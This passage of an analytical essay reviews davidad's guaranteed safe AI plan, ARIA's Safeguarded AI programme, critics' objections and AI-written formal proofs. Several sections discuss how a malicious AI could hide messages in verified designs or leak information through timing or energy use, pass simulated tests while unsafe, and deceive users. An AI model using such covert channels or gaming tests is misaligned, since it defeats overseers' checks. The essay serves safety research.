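Dividing the risk budget equally among actions would be wasteful, because most actions carry almost no risk. Developers could save the budget for the few risky ones. They would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each system or to all systems combined. If it applied to each, a thousand systems that just met it would together produce about one catastrophe a year.

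Collman objected that the threshold covers only what the specification counts as a catastrophe. He thought the vast majority of ways to stay below it could still be highly undesirable.

### Hidden influence in verified designs

Davidad himself pointed out a gap in the rule that AI should influence people only through agreed results. Engineering designs contain many details that don't affect whether they meet the specification. A malicious AI could use those details to pass harmful messages to the people who read the design, without invalidating the proof.

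Davidad proposed to deal with this in training, using a GFlowNet objective. A GFlowNet learns to produce many different solutions, each with a probability proportional to its score, instead of searching for a single best one. He expected the objective to penalise needlessly complex designs, and to penalise an AI for strongly favouring some designs over equally complex ones, which it would have to do to send a message. He thought this would reduce the risk to an acceptable level and wanted to fund an experiment on it by the end of 2025. The experiment would be modelled on sleeper-agent research, in which researchers deliberately train a model to hide bad behaviour and then test whether a safety method removes it.

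Collman replied that this amounted to promising that a malicious superintelligence could manipulate people only indirectly, which was less than he wanted from something called "guaranteed safe". He asked what assurance there was that hidden messages were the only mechanism. An AI can also mislead by leaving information out. He supposed that indirect manipulation without much added complexity would be very hard, but he expected such systems to be able to do many very hard things. He was also sceptical of any guarantee that depends on reducing one simple property, because reducing it enough to ensure safety would probably make the system useless. He wrote that the experiment was probably a good idea but suited the label "We haven't yet found a way in which this is unsafe".

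I think Collman is right about the word.

Experiments on a training penalty can provide evidence of safety, but they don't establish a bound. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a stricter approach, verifying that a solution is unique as well as correct. The AI can then only give the one right answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. Where uniqueness is too demanding, she would cap the entropy of the choice. If an AI picks from 1,024 acceptable designs, for example, its choice can convey up to ten bits.

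A commenter under Ammann's post asked how anybody would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and what share of economically valuable work would remain if AI could do only tasks with verifiably unique solutions. Another commenter read the proposal as assuming that people are safe from any attack of fewer than N bits, which would limit them to about N uses of the system. The commenter added that nobody knows a good value for N and that it must depend on time, since a thousand hostile bits in a minute are more dangerous than the same number over a year. The AI might also leak information through its response time or energy use.

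Ammann's method gives a bound on hidden messages, which davidad's penalty does not. It suits mathematical problems with one answer much better than ordinary engineering problems, which many designs can solve. It doesn't help if the specification is wrong, because the only solution to a badly stated problem can still be harmful.

### The robot factory

Commenting on Kolly and Segerie's explanation, a sceptic proposed a harder test than solar panels. The sceptic asked how davidad would make a superhumanly efficient factory for making robots, designed by a superintelligent AI, that its operators could prove safe. The sceptic considered this a minimal requirement for AI to be useful, and found it quite implausible that the plan could meet it. The sceptic also asked how the plan would allow AI to pilot household robots, write software that people run on their own computers, or design objects for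 manufacture.

The commenter took the plan to be a stable end state, because it doesn't allow people to automate safety research safely. If that is right, the range of permitted work matters a great deal, since people could not count on the AI to find a better arrangement.

A factory is harder to specify than a solar installation because its products leave the site. Engineers can write rules about how close a machine may come to a worker, but a specification for the factory's full effects would also have to cover what the robots it makes do in other people's homes and workplaces. Developers could limit the proof to the factory floor and verify each robot separately for each use. That would be more manageable, but the guarantee would no longer cover everything the factory causes.

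### Rules, virtues and language models

Some commenters doubted that the specification should be a list of prohibitions. One argued that deontic rules, which state what an agent must or must not do, are not enough in practice to produce behaviour people would approve of, and pointed to virtue ethics, which focuses on good character. Another liked using a language model's sense of virtue as an extra influence in training, but still wanted deontic guardrails good enough to avoid catastrophe. The two methods could work together, with the AI using learned judgement to choose among the plans that the prohibitions allow.

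Under *Safety First*, a commenter pointed out that language models have already read an enormous amount about what people value. Anyone who can control an AI well enough to stop it killing everybody could presumably also tell it to check with people before doing anything its language model considers a bad idea. The commenter agreed that safety is the smaller problem, comparing it to a zoo manual on how not to kill the orangutans, which might run to a few hundred pages. But a language model can handle far more than that, so a short specification helps only people who want to write it in mathematics.

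This is a reasonable argument for using language models to catch omissions. It is a weaker argument for using them to replace formal rules, because a capable AI searching for plans the model approves of may find ones that exploit the model's mistakes. The commenter accepted that a language model's judgement probably wouldn't hold up well against such a search, but thought it was much better than ignoring values altogether.

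### Ammann's case for smaller specifications

Ammann responds to two versions of the objection that nobody can write a good enough specification. The first is that formal rules will never capture what people mean by safety, so an AI will follow the rules as written but defeat their purpose. The second, which she quotes from the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, is that nobody can prove safety in an open world because people can't perfectly quantify their own ignorance.

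She replies that the specification only has to mark which states are acceptable in a particular setting. Developers can specify the task separately and treat the two together as a reach-avoid problem, in which the system has to reach a goal without entering a forbidden region. For an electricity grid, the goal might be to meet demand, and the forbidden region any state in which equipment overheats. With the backup controller she recommends, the verifier only has to check that the system stays recoverable. Engineers still have to define recovery, but for a grid this is much easier than defining a good life.

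As in davidad's plan, AI can search for gaps in the rules. Ammann also argues that other approaches face a similar mismatch between intention and specification, and that formal rules at least let different people inspect them. She contrasts this with Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles, because it isn't clear how those principles translate into behaviour. She acknowledges that being able to inspect a specification doesn't ensure that it matches what people intended.

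Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, raised a related problem while discussing debate with Collman. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides to help a human judge. Shah thought debate could serve as a specification within guaranteed safe AI, but that its flaws would then be less likely to be noticed, because the approach treats the specification as infallible. He thought there was far less than a 1% chance that developers would soon build transformative AI with specifications at the top two levels of the 2024 scale, though he could imagine such specifications in a few narrow domains.

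Ammann hopes that people will use the same workflow to produce many narrow applications, each with its own specification, that together cover a wide range of useful work. She does not expect one specification to cover everything an AI might do, and she excludes chatbots because natural language is too open to specify. The solar-panel robots fit this approach well, but the robot factory would require many specifications, and somebody would still have to check for harms that arise between them.

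## Was the plan worth backing?

Several people who supported davidad's plan in 2023 thought it would probably fail. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on AI risk, doubted that the technical hopes would work out. But in a remark that Kolly and Segerie quote, he gave davidad credit for having such hopes at all, and for having "a plan that is maybe feasible" if they came true. One commenter under their explanation was enthusiastic about testing one narrow technical part of the plan but hadn't looked closely at the rest. If that part worked, the commenter expected most of the benefit to come by routes other than the plan.

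Another commenter, who had spent more than 20 hours talking with davidad over two months, wanted to put a lot of resources into the plan. This commenter saw a 10–20% chance that it could become a credible alternative to scaling up language models within a couple of years. The chance that it would work must be lower, but that chance was still worth a lot to someone who thought, as this commenter did, that scaling at the current speed was close to certain to kill everyone. A reader who expected ordinary training to turn out reasonably well had much less reason to back an alternative.

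Kolly and Segerie called the plan crazy, but they said the problem was crazy too, and they preferred an unorthodox approach to none. They expected even a failed attempt to be of some use, because research on world models and on formalising what people want could help other projects. Much of that research also suits academics. Unlike most plans of its time, this one addressed misuse of AI as well as accidents.

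### Settling for less

One commenter thought davidad was aiming for "infeasible rigor", presumably to be more than 95% confident of success. The commenter expected to reach about 80% confidence with a less precise world model, by testing the AI in many different simulated worlds. If the AI behaved well in all of them, its good behaviour would not depend much on which world the developers built.

Another commenter explained that simulations of this kind are meant to show that an AI has good values, whereas davidad's plan allowed for an AI with bad values and relied on containing it with shielded hardware as well as proofs.

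The 80% is a guess, and it relies on tests, so an AI that recognised the simulations might pass them all even if it were unsafe. A one-in-five chance of failure is also very high if the failure would be permanent. Even so, the odds could be better than those of a rigorous plan that nobody finishes in time. Constructability, the fallback in which AI writes ordinary software without proofs, similarly gives up rigour for a better chance of being ready in time.

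### Time, money and agreement

Kolly and Segerie thought the plan would need AI that was already very close to general intelligence, because people could not write such a large world model without it. The major AI companies would then have to stop building larger models for at least a year while the work went on, and for longer if the simulation was slow to run.

Kolly and Segerie also thought an AI able to write the world model would be more capable than one able to publish at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They treated the ability to publish there as the threshold for AI that can improve itself. OpenAI's plan at the time was to have AI do alignment research, which AI might manage sooner. They concluded that OpenAI's plan "may still be more realistic", though they added that its automated researchers might well come up with something like davidad's plan.

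Dickson made a related objection, that if the method needs superintelligence to build its models, it will arrive too late. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann replies that the method needs only AI assistants like those programmers already use, with human experts auditing their work because a scheming system could plant errors. As evidence of progress, she notes that the best score on miniF2F, a set of competition problems for automated theorem provers, rose from 26% to 63% in a year. But miniF2F tests finding proofs, and Dickson's complaint was mainly about writing models and specifications. For those, she cites WorldCoder, an agent that writes programs to model its surroundings, though these are far simpler than an electricity grid.

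Davidad's claim that the project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, which cost several billion dollars, also met with disbelief. One sceptic found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy to build as the collider. Another commenter expected development to take about 60 years rather than six. Kolly and Segerie argue, on the other side, that people have already made Microsoft Flight Simulator and The Sims, and that AI will at some point be able to code such games quickly. They say davidad's project would then be "only a bit more difficult", since it would mean going through two million scientific papers, of which only a handful contain crucial information. But unlike a game, which only has to convince its players, a world model for safety proofs has to be right about events that nobody has seen, and checking that could cost far more than writing the code.

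The plan may cost more in lost economic value than in construction. A commenter on ARIA's first thesis objected to what they called a "95% safety tax", because the programme aimed for only 5% of the economic value that unconstrained AI would produce. At that rate, a company would earn £5 million from a verified system while a competitor that skipped verification earned £100 million. The commenter thought the plan would probably need worldwide enforcement, and someone replied that davidad had a governance plan as well. Another commenter took the 5% to apply only until the acute risk period ended. A temporary tax is easier to accept than a permanent one, but companies would be paying it when racing ahead is most tempting. Ammann argues that developers can spread the cost over time by using the same world model and specification for many AI systems. This makes each proof cheaper, but it doesn't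 recover the value of work that the gatekeeper blocks.

Somebody also has to decide whose demands the AI must meet. Kolly and Segerie asked whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, companies or future generations, how much weight each would have, and how anyone would measure their gains and losses. Davidad answered that governments and companies would be more willing to join a coalition if they knew how it would share the results, provided they believed that even the winner of a race might not survive. He expected different companies to be good at different parts of the system, so they could work together as countries did on the International Space Station. He accepted that somebody would still have to decide who gets bargaining power, and suggested citizens' assemblies or elected representatives. A bargaining algorithm can't make that decision, because it needs the stakeholders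 and their weights as inputs.

Ammann argues that proofs would make such agreements easier to keep. Rival countries could check a proof without trusting each other, and cryptography could let them do so without seeing each other's secrets. Dickson asked how anyone would know that a machine is the one the proof describes, with no hidden backdoor. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. Her 2026 thesis for ARIA still lists this as a problem that needs more research.

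Her case for funding guaranteed safe AI is more modest than the case for the 2022 plan. She wants it to be one part of a portfolio, and she has in mind AI systems that could copy themselves out of their owners' control or exploit human psychology, but couldn't discover new physics by thought alone. As she understood it, the leading AI companies had no concrete plan for such systems beyond hoping to have a better idea by the time those systems arrived. This is a good reason to fund some of the research, but it doesn't show that the research deserves more money than interpretability or better testing.

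### The roadmap after two years

Kolly and Segerie's post included an ambitious four-stage roadmap. About two years later, one of them reviewed the plan's progress against it.

| Stage | Planned date | What it involved | Verdict in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Early research | Third quarter of 2023 | A mathematical framework for world models; AI guidance for model checkers; a toy video game, then a smart grid; language models that write formal models | Framework in progress; no AI guidance and no game; language models "kind of already" there |
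| 2. Industry projects | Fourth quarter of 2023 | First projects inside AI companies | No longer meaningful, because of ARIA |
| 3. Commitments | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | AI companies collectively agree to invest more | "Almost here" |
| 4. Consortium | By 2029 | An international body builds the system | Coordination a bigger bottleneck than expected |

Overall, the reviewer thought the plan was on track for "the non-technical aspects" but not for the technical ones. Davidad had won $74 million over four years from ARIA, hired a large team of mathematicians and published a paper with famous co-authors, as the roadmap had advised. One reader of the 2023 post wrote that it had led them to work on initiatives such as that paper. The reviewer still considered the plan the only one that could produce an AI powerful enough to end the acute risk period, but thought this probably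 wouldn't happen in time.

"Almost here" is an optimistic description of the third stage. The roadmap called for AI companies to jointly commit their own resources, and described this as the critical step. A government grant and a position paper are useful preparation, but neither commits any company to anything.

The reviewer's main worry was that nobody had shown a working prototype, and this was the main thing stopping the reviewer from recommending "safe by design" research to policymakers. The roadmap had suggested an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario". The reviewer reasoned that if this was simple to build, somebody should have built it by now, and if it wasn't, people should know that.

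A commenter who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year had no idea what such a game could be, and Kosoy couldn't guess either. This left the commenter very sceptical of the plan, because the only part they knew anything about seemed to be nonsense. Someone else guessed that the plan meant running the gatekeeper inside a video game, and later found an ARIA funding call for small, self-contained prototypes in environments such as Atari games.

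The phrase does have a sensible reading. A programmer could give the model a set of possible rules for how the enemies move, without saying how likely each one is, and then look for a policy that keeps Mario alive under the worst of them. This needs only credal sets, which davidad had said were mostly what he meant by infra-Bayesianism. That may be why specialists in Kosoy's theory didn't recognise it. A small demonstration would have cleared up the confusion.

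The sceptic who proposed the robot-factory test also wanted minimal prototypes, because most of the technical work, as far as they knew, had gone into mathematical foundations. They expected prototypes to fail, which was a reason to build them early, and said a success would surprise many people. The sceptic and davidad had also disagreed about whether AI systems made before mid-2024 could run a Tesla factory on their own for a year at more than a tenth of its normal productivity. Davidad was much more optimistic. The sceptic wasn't sure how much this mattered to the plan, since GPT-4 isn't clearly much easier to prove things about than a smarter model. But the factory disagreement suggests that they differed partly over how much people could get out of existing AI, which a prototype would also have tested.

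### ARIA changes course

ARIA had set aside £18 million for a competition to select a team that would develop the machine-learning abilities the gatekeeper workflow needed. It cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications were due to close. Davidad explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon appear anyway, and that he probably would not have selected any team. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping the competition immediately.

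The money went to software tools for writing and checking formal models. Davidad's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the connections now made over the open internet between pieces of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. He chose computing partly because results come faster there than in physical industries. He also hoped AI companies would train their models on the tools, because a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests.

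In spring 2026 davidad handed the programme to Ammann after almost three years. The handover is little evidence of how the plan was going, since directors typically serve for three years with a possible two-year extension, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026).

The programme has a new director, but the change in its aims is bigger. In the first thesis, the hope was that successful demonstrations would persuade the world to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Timely agreement on this now looks less likely, so the programme in the second thesis aims to make society more resilient instead. It ends in late 2027, and Ammann measures its narrow success by working applications and the tools behind them. She also leaves open whether people can assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, which affects how far anyone can rely on AI to do the modelling.

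This is a reasonable response to the criticism about prototypes, because a firewall either withstands attack or doesn't. But a successful one would not show whether people can model enough of the world to let a superhuman AI end the acute risk period. Some early supporters accepted such long odds because of that goal.

### Davidad changes his mind

By 2026 davidad had also come to doubt one of the plan's original assumptions. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), he told Gabriel Alfour, who wants AI development to slow down, that alignment now looked "much much easier than I had thought". A natural abstraction is a concept that many different minds would arrive at independently because it describes the world efficiently. Davidad thought language models had learned a natural abstraction of good somewhere between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. He had once feared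 that AI could become strategically brilliant without any moral understanding, as the game-playing program AlphaZero had. He still thought this possible, but said the most efficient way to build capable AI had turned out to involve learning nearly all human concepts, including moral ones.

Davidad's confidence came largely from talking to the models. He thought people with more than a thousand hours of experience could judge a new model in about two hours, and that existing benchmarks did not capture well what these people were judging. Alfour objected that the models regularly lied to him, that neither people nor machines had discovered what goodness is, and that long conversations with a language model change the person's judgement. Davidad agreed that models often deceive their users. He blamed reinforcement learning on coding tasks and hostile instructions from developers, and he distinguished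 having learned a concept from acting on it reliably. He said he would have stayed away from language models if his priority had been his epistemic integrity.

In a second conversation, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, Vals and davidad discussed what people should do if davidad is right. Davidad still saw a 5–8% risk, which he considered unacceptable. But he now favoured letting AI improve itself faster, because openly available models were already close to having dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and good AI would have to build defences against them. He thought a pause would have been better in 2023. He had also lost most of his hope in international governance, because governments were less interested in it and he no longer thought anyone could stop powerful AI from spreading.

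Readers on LessWrong were interested but mostly unconvinced. One accepted that models were getting better at understanding goodness, but said that a model may know what is good and not care, and that a group of well-meaning systems can still do harm. Another thought that either the models had fooled an expert on AI risk into believing they were safe, or he was right and the technical problem was basically solved. A third couldn't see how anybody could have enough evidence that today's good behaviour would survive a major change in how AI works, but wouldn't have bet against davidad at 20 to 1. Davidad's deeper argument is that minds in different possible worlds would converge on a shared way of behaving. A commenter called this theory "only a promissory note".

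The sceptics have the stronger argument here. Davidad's impressions are hard for anyone else to check, and a model that had learned to please him would give him similar impressions. He did say that OpenAI's o3, whose training relied heavily on rewards for verifiably correct answers, seemed less well aligned than Opus 4.5, whose training relied more on feedback from AI. But the models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

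Davidad still wants proofs, but for a less demanding purpose. In 2022 he wanted them so that people could use an AI whose motives they didn't trust. He now wants them mainly to catch the failures of AI that he thinks is mostly well-meaning. He told Alfour that he would not trust language models in critical systems without formal verification tools, and he told Vals that verification helps to remove the errors and deceptions that remain.

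### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Formal verification used to be extremely slow. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. CompCert, a verified compiler, took about three person-years. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines. This is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, but line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, and the seL4 team proved much more about their program.

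The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source software on generated inputs to find crashes. Claude turned these tests into proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could not cover them all. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and for some libraries it had to fix bugs before it could complete the proof.

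This is strong evidence that AI can produce some proofs cheaply, and it supports ARIA's decision not to fund those abilities itself. It also weakens one of the objections about cost, because Fabien's question about zero-days was partly whether anyone could afford verified software.

But the proofs cover 239 entry points to the libraries, and another program may use the same code differently. They apply to single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so they don't rule out a fault in a real chip. A library can also have the proven properties and still give wrong answers, as when an image decoder never crashes but produces the wrong picture.

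The project also avoided the two tasks that critics of davidad's plan considered hardest. Its world model describes a computer rather than a city, and engineers designed the computer to follow written rules. Nearly everybody would accept its specification for nearly any program, so nobody had to negotiate over what counts as harm. The proofs concern ordinary code rather than the behaviour of a neural network. In the second thesis, Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, safety will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check.
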